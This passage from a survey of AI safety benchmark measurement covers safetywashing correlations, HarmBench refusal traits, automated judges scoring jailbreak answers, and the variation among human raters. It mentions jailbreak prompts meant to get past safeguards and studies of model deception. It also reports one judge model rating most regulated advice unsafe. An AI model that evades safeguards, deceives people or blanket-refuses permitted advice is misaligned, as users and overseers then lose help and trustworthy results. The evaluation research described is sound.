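| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoids stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench correlate with capability about as strongly as capability benchmarks correlate with each other. Ren and colleagues call this the jangle fallacy, the mistaken belief that two constructs differ because they have different names.

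A common factor like this can make two benchmarks correlate by itself. If ETHICS and TruthfulQA had nothing in common except capability, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with capability, $0.82 \times 0.81$, or about 0.67. (This rule is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for rank correlations.) A researcher who found that correlation might conclude that both benchmarks measure some general good character, when capability alone would be enough to produce the correlation.

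To see what is left after allowing for capability, one can calculate the partial correlation:

$$r_{12 \cdot g} = \frac{r_{12} - r_1 r_2}{\sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - r_2^2)}}$$

Here $r_{12}$ is the observed correlation between two benchmarks, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their correlations with capability. If ETHICS and TruthfulQA had an observed correlation of 0.75, their partial correlation would be only about 0.25. Desai and colleagues suggest removing the common dimension in future work, but their published correlations still include it. This is another reason not to treat the high agreement among capability benchmarks as proof that each one measures the quality it is named for.

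Capability can also push scores on two benchmarks in opposite directions. TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test both test honesty in a broad sense, but capability alone would give them a correlation of about $0.81 \times (-0.67)$, or −0.54. In *Safetywashing*, more capable models repeated fewer misconceptions but flattered users more. A developer could therefore improve a model's truthfulness score just by making the model larger, while its sycophancy score got worse.

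Sometimes capability affects a score through the scoring formula. For example, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration on which lower is better, is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy plus $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that are correct at a given level of confidence.

| Model | Confidence | Correct | Squared gap | $p(1-p)$ | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
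| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

An overconfident model can have a better Brier score than a perfectly calibrated one because it gets more answers right. Among the chat models in *Safetywashing*, good Brier scores had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy. Two calibration benchmarks could therefore rank models quite differently even if they used identical answers.

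BBQ, a test of social bias, shows how this can affect published safety claims. One of its questions describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may pick John because of a stereotype or because of poor reasoning. Desai and colleagues took BBQ accuracy's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring signs, and subtracted its average correlation with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy behaves more like a reasoning test than a bias test. In the same check, OR-Bench fit its over-refusal label far better than any capability label they tried, which suggests that the method doesn't classify every safety benchmark as a capability benchmark.

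BBQ accuracy averages the ambiguous and disambiguated questions, but *Safetywashing* found that the two had opposite relationships with capability. BBQ accuracy may therefore resemble reasoning mainly because of the disambiguated questions, although the two studies used different models. Either way, the average is a doubtful measure of bias. Yet BBQ was the only bias benchmark reported when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched, according to Desai and colleagues.

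A benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still measure something else too. If more capable models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, a good test of truthfulness should correlate with capability, and subtracting capability would remove part of what the test is meant to measure. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have one. Ren and colleagues conclude only that higher scores on benchmarks highly correlated with capability are not evidence of progress specific to safety.

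### Inside HarmBench

Comparing total scores makes most sense if each total measures one thing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, by Stewart, Botter and colleagues, tests whether this is true of refusal, using results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University. Four of the leaderboard's datasets could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests. On three of them, SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%. Almost every model passed almost every prompt, so these datasets could hardly distinguish between the models. Low correlations between them would also be weak evidence that they measure different qualities, because small random differences can change the rankings when scores are so close.

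HarmBench was the only benchmark left to analyse, and its average pass rate was 67%. The researchers used 398 of its prompts: 199 direct requests, 99 requests with a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two language models judged each answer, and an answer passed only if both gave it full marks.

Stewart and colleagues mainly used a version of item response theory in which prompts also differ in sharpness, $a_i$:

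$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

On a prompt with a sharpness of 2, a model whose trait is one unit above the prompt's difficulty passes 88% of the time, and a model one unit below passes 12%. With a sharpness of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. Psychometricians call sharpness "discrimination", and it describes a single prompt, not agreement between benchmarks. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same pass rate can receive different trait estimates in such a statistical model, because they may have failed prompts of different sharpness.

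The researchers hid 20% of the results, fitted several versions to the rest and used them to predict the hidden results. They repeated this with five random splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the actual result. A lower loss is better. The last column converts each loss into a typical probability.

| Version | Traits | Log-loss | Typical probability |
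|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty and sharpness | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Difficulty only | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| Difficulty, sharpness and a minimum chance of passing | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Difficulty and sharpness, by type of prompt | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| Difficulty and sharpness, by category of harm | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

The loss of 0.470 makes a single trait look worse than it is. The one-trait version with difficulty and sharpness includes the difficulty-only version as a special case but predicts much worse, so it was evidently overfitted or poorly estimated. The fair comparison is between the best one-trait version, with a loss of 0.322, and the three-trait version, with a loss of 0.258. Three traits did better in all five splits, and also when every prompt had the same sharpness (0.263 compared with 0.330).

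So one trait is not enough, but it's unclear from the results how many there are. Seven traits did barely better than three, and when the software found its own traits, every number from two to ten gave a loss between 0.28 and 0.29.

Copyright accounts for much of the separation. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues plausibly suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training, while refusing to help with a weapon depends on its disposition to refuse. After they removed the copyright prompts, two traits still predicted better than one in every split, but the second trait lowered the loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. A user who wants a refusal score could therefore leave out copyright and measure something much closer to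 a single quality.

### Developer differences

If HarmBench measured only one trait, two models with the same level of that trait should be equally likely to pass any given prompt, whoever built them. Psychometricians call a departure from this differential item functioning. A difference in average scores alone does not qualify. Open models in the study passed 51% of the prompts and closed models passed 78%, but no prompt showed a clear difference between open and closed models with the same estimated level of the trait.

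Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated trait and, within each band, compared the two groups' odds of passing each prompt. For example, if six of eight OpenAI models in a band pass a prompt (odds of 3 to 1) and two of four Anthropic models pass it (odds of 1 to 1), the odds ratio is 3. They then combined the bands into one ratio for each prompt. To set a threshold for this ratio, they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference.

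When models were matched on a single trait for the whole benchmark, this test flagged 13 prompts and a second statistical method flagged 17. When they were matched separately for direct, contextual and copyright prompts, the test flagged one and the second method flagged two.

In an invented example, a benchmark has 200 direct requests and 100 copyright requests. One developer's model passes 95% of the direct requests and 50% of the copyright requests, while another developer's model passes 80% of both. Each model passes 240 requests in total, so they look equally good at refusing, but the first fails many more copyright requests. If each developer's other models behave similarly, a test that matches models on total score will flag the copyright requests. If the researcher matches models on copyright score instead, the test compares the first model with others that pass half of the copyright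 requests, and the flags disappear.

The developers in this example still differ on copyright. Matching models on narrower traits only moved that difference from individual prompts into the copyright score. Stewart and colleagues give the same caution about their own result, because they estimated each narrower trait from the prompts they were testing. The drop from 13 flags to one is consistent with the total score mixing different behaviours, but it does not show that OpenAI and Anthropic models behave alike. When the researchers instead matched models within HarmBench's seven harm categories, a few differences on cybercrime prompts remained.

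### Small pools of related models

Designers of human tests often have results from thousands of people, while Stewart and colleagues had 81 models and nearly five times as many prompts. With so few models for so many prompts, estimates for single prompts can be very unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this by splitting their models in half, finding the 25 sharpest prompts with one half, and re-estimating their sharpness with the other. On HarmBench, the prompts kept only 38% of their original sharpness, or 76% when the researchers added assumptions that discourage extreme estimates. Findings about broad groups of prompts are thus more reliable than findings about any one prompt.

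The models are also not independent. HELM Safety lists Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking, and models from one developer often share training data and methods. If a few developers had trained all their models to refuse copyright requests, that alone could make copyright look like a separate trait. The separation would be real for those models but might not appear in others. Desai and colleagues partly accounted for this by resampling whole model families to estimate the uncertainty of their correlations. The random splits in the HarmBench study held out single results rather than whole models or families, so they do not test whether the three traits would also fit models from a new developer.

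The pool of models also affects which benchmarks are useful. The three saturated datasets might still separate weaker models, while HarmBench may stop separating stronger ones. The newest models in the HELM Safety results date from November 2025. HELM Safety also uses two judges of its own instead of the classifier supplied with HarmBench. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the original scoring could have produced a different pattern of passes and failures.

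## Measurement: the same answers under different automated judges

Several teams have each scored a single set of answers with more than one automated judge to isolate the judge's effect on a benchmark's scores. Because the prompts and answers stay the same, any difference in score comes from the judge's underlying model, its instructions, or the cutoff that turns its output into a verdict.

Comparing judges on the same answers works only if no judge influenced which answers the researchers collected. Some safety tests send a model variations of a request until a judge labels an answer harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that any other judge then scores a set of answers that the original judge helped to select.

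### Eight judges and 1,040 answers

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, sent 520 harmful requests to each of two small open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, in a form meant to get past their safeguards. They scored the 1,040 answers with eight judges from published research: a search for refusal phrases, three classifiers, and GPT-4o with four sets of instructions. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts.

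The annotator counted 48 answers, or 4.6%, as harmful. The judges' harm rates for individual models ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, with both extremes for Llama-3. Yet the judges disagreed about only 112 of the 1,040 answers. All eight agreed on the rest, passing 918 and flagging 10. The disputed answers include 39 of the 48 that the annotator considered harmful, so the judges agreed mainly about answers that were plainly safe.

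The table covers six of the eight judges, with both models' answers combined.

| Judge | What it flags | Answers flagged | Harmful answers missed | False alarms | Kappa with annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes or no | Answers that meet stated criteria for harm | 47 | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe text | 65 | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| Phrase search | Any answer without a refusal phrase | 68 | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
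| HarmBench classifier | Clear examples of the requested behaviour | 33 | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5 | Answers that score at least 3, with no stated criteria | 48 | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Text in its harm categories, whatever the request was | 58 | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |

A judge can match the annotator's total and still flag some different answers. GPT-4o, scoring on a scale of 1 to 5, flagged 48 answers, as many as the annotator, but only 32 of them were answers the annotator had flagged. OpenAI Moderation flagged only 13 of the answers the annotator flagged. It still agreed with the annotator on 92% of all answers, because both passed nearly everything.

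These kappas measure how closely each judge agrees with one person's reading of one set of criteria. Wan and colleagues treat that person's labels as a reference point rather than the truth, and another annotator's labels might have ranked the judges differently.

### Cutoffs

Converting GPT-4o's scores from 1 to 5 into a rate of harmful answers requires a cutoff. Counting scores of 3 or more as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%. Counting only scores of 5, as some published studies do, reduced the rate to 1.3% and agreement with the annotator from a kappa of 0.65 to 0.31.

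Another of the GPT-4o judges used a scale of 0 to 10, and its rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% whichever cutoff the researchers tried. Most of its scores were close to 0 or 10, so changing the cutoff reclassified few answers. The cutoff matters most when a judge gives many scores in the middle of its scale, and readers can't tell from a published rate alone whether the judge did so.

### Different definitions of harm

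The judges disagree partly because they count different things as harm. Llama-3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged the story as violent, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as an obvious parody and passed it. OpenAI Moderation also has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 harmful answers it missed were responses to requests for misinformation. A benchmark that lists misinformation among its harms could therefore fail to measure it because of the judge it uses, and so cover less than its stated scope.

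Other disagreements were plain errors. OpenAI Moderation reads only the answer, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

Readers of a study often can't tell which definition its judge applied. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers that test models with harmful requests and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others adopted a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge to define harm.

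*Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) found lower agreement in a much larger collection. Seven judges scored 563,216 answers from 16 models, and their Fleiss' kappa was about 0.23. Agreement between pairs of judges varied widely. The SORRY-Bench and AILuminate judges had a kappa of 0.668, although they ran on models from different companies. StrongReject, which rates how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, had a kappa of only 0.033 with the paper's own Claude-based judge. Both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so their disagreement must come from their instructions and scoring rules.

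Jeon and colleagues describe a systematic divide between judges that score compliance, such as StrongReject, and classifiers that match text against a policy taxonomy, such as LlamaGuard. The two can disagree even when both apply their definitions correctly. If a user asks for a cruel joke about a coworker and the model writes one, a compliance judge would flag the answer because the model complied, but a classifier whose policy covers hatred of social groups and not personal insults would pass it.

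So part of the apparent measurement divergence is a hidden difference of construct, though Jeon and colleagues don't estimate how large a part. They raised kappa to about 0.81 by discarding the 45% of answers that one to four of the seven judges had flagged, but an increase was almost inevitable because those were the disputed answers.

A hidden difference of this kind can also change rankings. Young (2026) found this in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, using a test related to honesty. Twelve open models had answered questions that contained a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. In the 10,276 cases where a model had switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

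A search for set phrases found acknowledgements in 74.4% of cases. Adding three language models to check whatever the search missed raised this to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 found acknowledgements in 69.7%. The combined method and Claude differed most on hints that invited the model to defer to somebody's opinion, where the combined method found acknowledgements in 97.3% of cases and Claude in 53.9%. In 883 of these cases only the combined method found an acknowledgement, and in two only Claude did.

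Young explains that the search counted any mention of the hint, whereas Claude was told to look for reasoning that relied on it. Switching from the looser definition to the stricter one moved Qwen3.5-27B from first to seventh of 12 models and OLMo-3.1-32B from ninth to third. The looser definition might suit someone who wants models to disclose every influence, but anyone who wants an accurate account of why the model answered as it did would need the stricter one.

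### Agreement by safety criterion

Judges agree more on some features of an answer than on others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the same 356 pairs of English requests and answers, with six yes-or-no questions about each answer. In 300 pairs, the user wanted regulated advice or an automated decision, for example on credit or hiring. The other 56 concerned more overt harms such as violence and crime. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha among the six judges.

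| Question about the answer | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and other overt harms |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Does it take account of cultural cues? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The judges agreed slightly less than chance would predict on whether regulated advice was safe, although their verdicts matched 74% of the time. A single dissenting judge could produce figures like these. If five judges passed every answer and the sixth failed every answer, pairs of verdicts would match 67% of the time, but alpha would be negative, which means agreement below chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 did stand out in this way, rating most of the advice unsafe on the ground that a language model should not advise people in regulated fields.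 A written rule can settle this kind of dispute, as AILuminate's does by checking whether the answer includes a disclaimer.

Some verdicts also changed when the researchers reworded an answer without altering its content. When judging the safety of the advice, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching verdicts on different wordings 78% of the time, compared with 85% for Claude Haiku 4.5. All the original answers came from GPT-4o-mini, so the study can't show whether the six judges would rank models differently.

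### Changed models and inputs

Developers usually validate a judge on one collection of answers, and other researchers then apply it to new models and new kinds of input. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested how accurate four judges remain under such changes. They presented 100 HarmBench requests to four open models in five ways and had people label 6,642 of the answers. They then drew a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, on which guessing would be right half the time, and found that the judges did little better. With plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

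Choosing a better cutoff would not have made these judges reliable. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the type of input. Guessing gives 0.5. When a judge ranks answers in nearly random order, no cutoff can reliably separate the harmful ones from the rest.

However, the "coin flip" result applies to a selected sample of answers, not to ordinary test results. People labelled only answers that another judge, StrongReject, had already flagged, and they considered just 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful. The sample therefore contains few plain refusals and many answers that had already misled one judge. Selecting answers this way can make any judge look much worse. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier agreed with the annotator on 97% of all 1,040 answers, but on only about 80% of the 112 disputed ones. The human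 labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also measured compliance, even if the content was wrong or would not work, so judges that match text to a policy taxonomy may have scored lower because they applied a different definition of harm.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports much better results on 400 human-labelled answers that included refusals. Five of the six methods ran on the same language model, so they differed mainly in procedure. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged answers that are harmful with the share of harmful answers flagged, ranged from 81.2% to 92.5%. On a second collection without refusals, the weakest method's score fell to 69.6%, while that of JADES, the best, fell only to 89.3%. JADES breaks each request into smaller questions and scores them separately. Its developers also created the larger collection, but it came first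 on both.

Rewriting requests affects some combinations of judge and harm category more than others. In a Chinese-language test with 35,508 answers to rewritten requests, *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) found that judges disagreed with the reference labels more than they did on the original requests in 45 of 49 such combinations. A judge whose errors vary by harm category could favour one model over another because the two models fail on different subjects.

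### Level shifts and ranking changes

A judge that is stricter with every model changes the level of the scores, while one that is stricter with only some models can change their order. The score that judge $j$ gives model $m$ has four parts:

$$s_{mj} = \mu + \theta_m + \delta_j + \gamma_{mj}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\theta_m$ is how far the model differs from it across all judges, $\delta_j$ is the judge's general strictness, and $\gamma_{mj}$ is any extra strictness towards that model. When one judge scores two models, its general strictness cancels out of the difference:

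$$s_{1j} - s_{2j} = (\theta_1 - \theta_2) + (\gamma_{1j} - \gamma_{2j})$$

Suppose one judge finds 10% of Model 1's answers harmful and 12% of Model 2's. A second judge whose rates are five points higher for both models would report 15% and 17%, which keeps the order. A third whose rates are five points higher for Model 1 but only one point higher for Model 2 would report 15% and 13%, which reverses it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analyses general chat benchmarks in this way and shows that adding prompts can't remove the part of a judge's bias that is specific to a model. A larger test with the same judge only measures that judge's preference more precisely.

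In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) changed only the wording of a judge's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' answers to 400 HarmBench requests under 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The table shows the percentage of answers judged harmful under three of these versions.

| Model | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
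|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 29.0 | 37.5 |
| GLM-5 | 8.3 | 15.0 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 16.8 | 21.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

DeepSeek V3's rate almost triples between wordings A and C, but the six models stay in the same order. Under wording B, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swap places. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, averages 0.89 across all pairs of wordings. This means that on average roughly one of the 15 model pairs changes order between two wordings, usually a pair with similar rates.

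The shift varies between models, even when their ranking stays the same. The gap between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 grows from 10 points under wording A to 32 under wording C. The size of the gap doesn't matter to a buyer who only wants the safest model, but it does matter to one who is weighing differences in safety against differences in price.

Changes in wording had the largest effect on copyright requests, where they moved the share of answers judged harmful by up to 39.6 points. In every other category, the share moved by no more than 5.4 points. Zhang suggests that copyright answers are open to interpretation, for instance when a model paraphrases a protected text. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which wording is most accurate.

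Errors change rankings when they fall unevenly on different models. Let $t$ be the true share of harmful answers, $r$ the share of harmful answers that a judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The reported rate is

$$\text{reported rate} = r\,t + f\,(1 - t)$$

If $r$ and $f$ are the same for two models, the reported difference between them is $(r - f)(t_1 - t_2)$. As long as the judge catches harmful answers more often than it flags harmless ones, it shrinks the true difference but keeps its direction. If the error rates vary between models, the reported difference can be larger than the true one or point in the opposite direction.

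In Wan and colleagues' comparison of Llama-2 and Llama-3, a company would have chosen Llama-3 as the safer model if it relied on the HarmBench classifier and Llama-2 if it relied on OpenAI Moderation. The annotator counted 22 harmful answers from Llama-2 and 26 from Llama-3, a difference that could easily be chance. The HarmBench classifier missed five of Llama-2's and 16 of Llama-3's, mostly misinformation, so it reported harmful answer rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3. OpenAI Moderation reported 3.5% and 7.7%, because it flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that the annotator considered harmless, nearly all of them refusals. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the OpenAI Moderation gap is statistically significant. Six of the eight judges put the two models within one percentage point of each other.

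Automated judges can agree closely when they share detailed criteria. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests whether models recognise and respond to physical risks, had three language models score the same answers from five models against fixed reference answers and criteria. No score moved by more than 1.5 points, and only models within 1.9 points of each other changed places. For deception, *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.80 between its two strongest independent judges, which had identical instructions. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that changing the judge changed the measured rates, but every judge found more deception when models were told to deceive.

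*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that most disagreement between reliable judges concerns the level of scores rather than their order, and therefore cancels out when comparing models. The paper's larger judges usually differed by no more than one step on a five-step severity scale, but it did not measure how much of the disagreement was about level and how much about order. The argument also does not cover weak judges, since the smallest judge gave mild or passing grades to 44% of the cases that the strongest judge rated serious.

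### Comparison with ESG ratings

The closest ESG parallel is direct carbon emissions, where two agencies gave different scores to nearly the same figures. Moving a cutoff from 3 to 5 has the same kind of effect. Choosing between a compliance taxonomy and a policy taxonomy is like choosing whether to measure labour practices by staff turnover or by lawsuits.

The headline figures are harder to compare. Because Berg and colleagues rescaled the ESG ratings, an agency's general strictness never counted as disagreement. Rescaling the judges' results in the same way would remove much of the variation between them. For example, wordings A and C give very different rates, but their results for the six models have a Pearson correlation of about 0.94, compared with an average of 0.54 between ESG agencies. A high correlation is easy to reach here because the six models differ widely in safety, and wordings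 A and C share a judge, a set of answers and a definition. ESG measurement divergence also includes differences in indicators and raw data, which the judge studies deliberately hold fixed.

For these reasons, the judge studies don't yield a percentage comparable to the 56% of ESG disagreement that comes from measurement. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, does report a share for safety. Three judges scored 141 answers to AILuminate prompts, and terms involving the judges accounted for 73% of the variance of the average safety score. But this figure describes the uncertainty of an average, not the gap between two raters' scores for the same models, and the calculation has no terms for scope or weight. The share also depends on the number of answers. With ten times as many, differences between them would largely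 average out, and the judges' share would rise even if the judges behaved the same.

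## Human raters: error, unclear rules and different values

Researchers usually validate an automated judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, so the validation is only as reliable as those labels. People disagree about safety, and few validation studies collect enough labels to find out why. Wan and colleagues used one annotator, and MLCommons took the majority vote of three.

### Three sources of disagreement

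Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three reasons why two people might label the same answer differently.

The first source of disagreement is rater error. Suppose the instructions tell raters to judge only a chatbot's last reply. A user makes a racist remark and the chatbot refuses to go along with it, but a rater marks the reply unsafe because of what the user wrote. The rater has misread instructions that clearly cover this case.

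The second cause of disagreement is an unclear rule. For example, a policy might ban "offensive language", and a chatbot might quote a slur while explaining its history to a student. If one rater flags the answer and another passes it, neither has made a mistake, because the policy has no rule on quotation.

The third cause of disagreement is a difference in values, which remains even when the rule is clear. Two parents are asked whether they would want their own 13-year-old to read a frank answer about contraception. Both understand the question but answer it differently. The developer could make their labels agree by adding a rule that such answers are safe for readers aged 13 and over, but neither parent would have changed their mind.

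The remedy for rater error is better training and checks, and the remedy for unclear rules is to rewrite them. When raters hold different values, someone has to decide whose views should count. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear rules and different values overlap, since clarifying a rule often means making a value judgment.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers for *Data Annotation as Measurement*. They identified five sources of disagreement: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. Impossibility is a useful addition because, for example, nobody can tell whether a dose of medicine is safe for a child if the conversation doesn't give the child's weight. Harvey and colleagues also warn that agreement doesn't rule out error, since annotators may all misread the instructions in the same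 way.

### Inferring the rule a rater applies

Asking raters to explain every label is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues therefore infer each rater's rule from the labels alone, in three steps:

1. A language model lists the words and phrases in a dataset that bear on safety, and software merges them into a vocabulary of concepts. One dataset produced 483, such as "ammunition".
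2. Software marks which concepts appear in each text. The concepts record facts, such as the mention of a weapon, and not whether the mention is harmful.
3. For each rater, a simple statistical model learns to predict the labels from the concepts.

One version of the model is

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + \sum_c w_c x_c)}}, \qquad w_c \ge 0$$

where $x_c$ is 1 if concept $c$ is present and 0 if not, and $w_c$ is how strongly the concept pushes this rater towards "unsafe". No weight can be negative, so a concept can only count against a text. Another version learns rules of the form "unsafe if A and B are present, or if C is". Comparing two raters then means listing the concepts or rules that only one of them uses.

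**Language models as annotators.** Oesterling and colleagues validated the method on labels from five language models. The logistic version predicted each annotator's labels on held-out texts with 73% to 82% accuracy. On one of the two datasets, any two annotators agreed on 80% to 90% of the texts, so another annotator's labels would have predicted them about as well as the inferred rule did, or better.

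In a second test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the method correctly identified which subject each version ignored. In a third test, they edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that the inferred rule relied on. The annotator's new label matched the rule's prediction in most cases, although some edits only added a disclaimer. The method can therefore find a large difference in subject matter, but these tests don't show how well it detects subtle ones.

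**People as annotators.** For human labels, Oesterling and colleagues used a dataset from Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, in which 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. They inferred rules for each person and compared them with rules inferred from safety experts' labels. The method doesn't sort the extra rules into slips, ambiguity and values. The researchers did that by reading them:

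- Some people's rules depended on what the user had written. The researchers classed this as a slip, because the task was to judge the chatbot's reply.
- Others marked a reply unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers classed this as ambiguity, because the instructions didn't cover either case.
- Rules inferred from the majority label within a demographic group sometimes differed between groups, which the researchers attributed to values. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

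The classification is open to doubt. A rater who marks a polite reply to a racist user as unsafe may have misread the task, or may think the chatbot should have objected. Two age groups may differ over the flat-Earth reply because they read a vague instruction differently. Oesterling and colleagues say that the method shows what raters disagree about, but not why. They also analysed labels from all 123 raters, including 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Some apparent rules may therefore reflect carelessness. The method predicted the original human labels of the two validation datasets with 90% and 76% accuracy, but Oesterling and colleagues report no such test for individual raters.

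### Differences between groups of raters

Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, too few to measure how opinions are split. If 30% of people consider an answer unsafe, a panel of three will include none of them about a third of the time ($0.7^3 = 0.34$). Aroyo and colleagues kept 104 raters after exclusions, enough to estimate that 30% share to within about nine percentage points.

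Comparisons between groups are less precise because they are limited by the number of raters, not by the 36,400 sets of ratings they gave. The 104 raters were 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial people. Which group agreed most among themselves also depended on the statistic used. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, but white raters were the most likely to choose their own group's most popular answer.

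Groups can also use the same rating scale differently. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, measured how strongly people's scores from 0 to 4 respond to the severity of a violation. Severity has no direct measure, so they used two substitutes: the verdicts of trained raters following guidelines, and the scores of everybody outside the group in question. For each group they asked two things:

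- **Does a higher score mean a more severe violation?** Suppose the trained raters consider 10% of the images that a group scored 1 to be unsafe, 30% of those it scored 2, 60% of those it scored 3 and 90% of those it scored 4. Each step up the scale is informative. If the figures were 10%, 50%, 50% and 50%, a score of 4 would mean no more than a 2.
- **Does the group tell unsafe images from safe ones?** This is roughly the chance that an unsafe image gets a higher score than a safe one.

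On a set of AI-generated images, Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the first question when the trained raters were the standard, but about as well as other groups on the second. When the rest of the crowd was the standard, Black groups did worst on both. These differences are statistically significant, but which group comes last depends on the standard, so a low result here doesn't mean that a group rates badly. On a second dataset, of 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity, groups for whom religion is important had lower results on the first question when other raters were the standard.

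How much of the variation between people do such groups explain? Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records and found only eight datasets that give both the demographics and the geographic background of their raters. They modelled each rating as

$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

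where $u_i$ is how harshly rater $i$ scores in general, $v_j$ is how harmful item $j$ seems to raters in general, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remainder. They then added demographics (age, gender and, where available, ethnicity) and measured how much the variance of $u_i$ fell. They did the same with cultural zones, which group countries by their answers to the World Values Survey.

| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Fall with demographics | Fall with cultural zone |
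|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 636 | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | about 1,300 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 10.5% | 1.7% |
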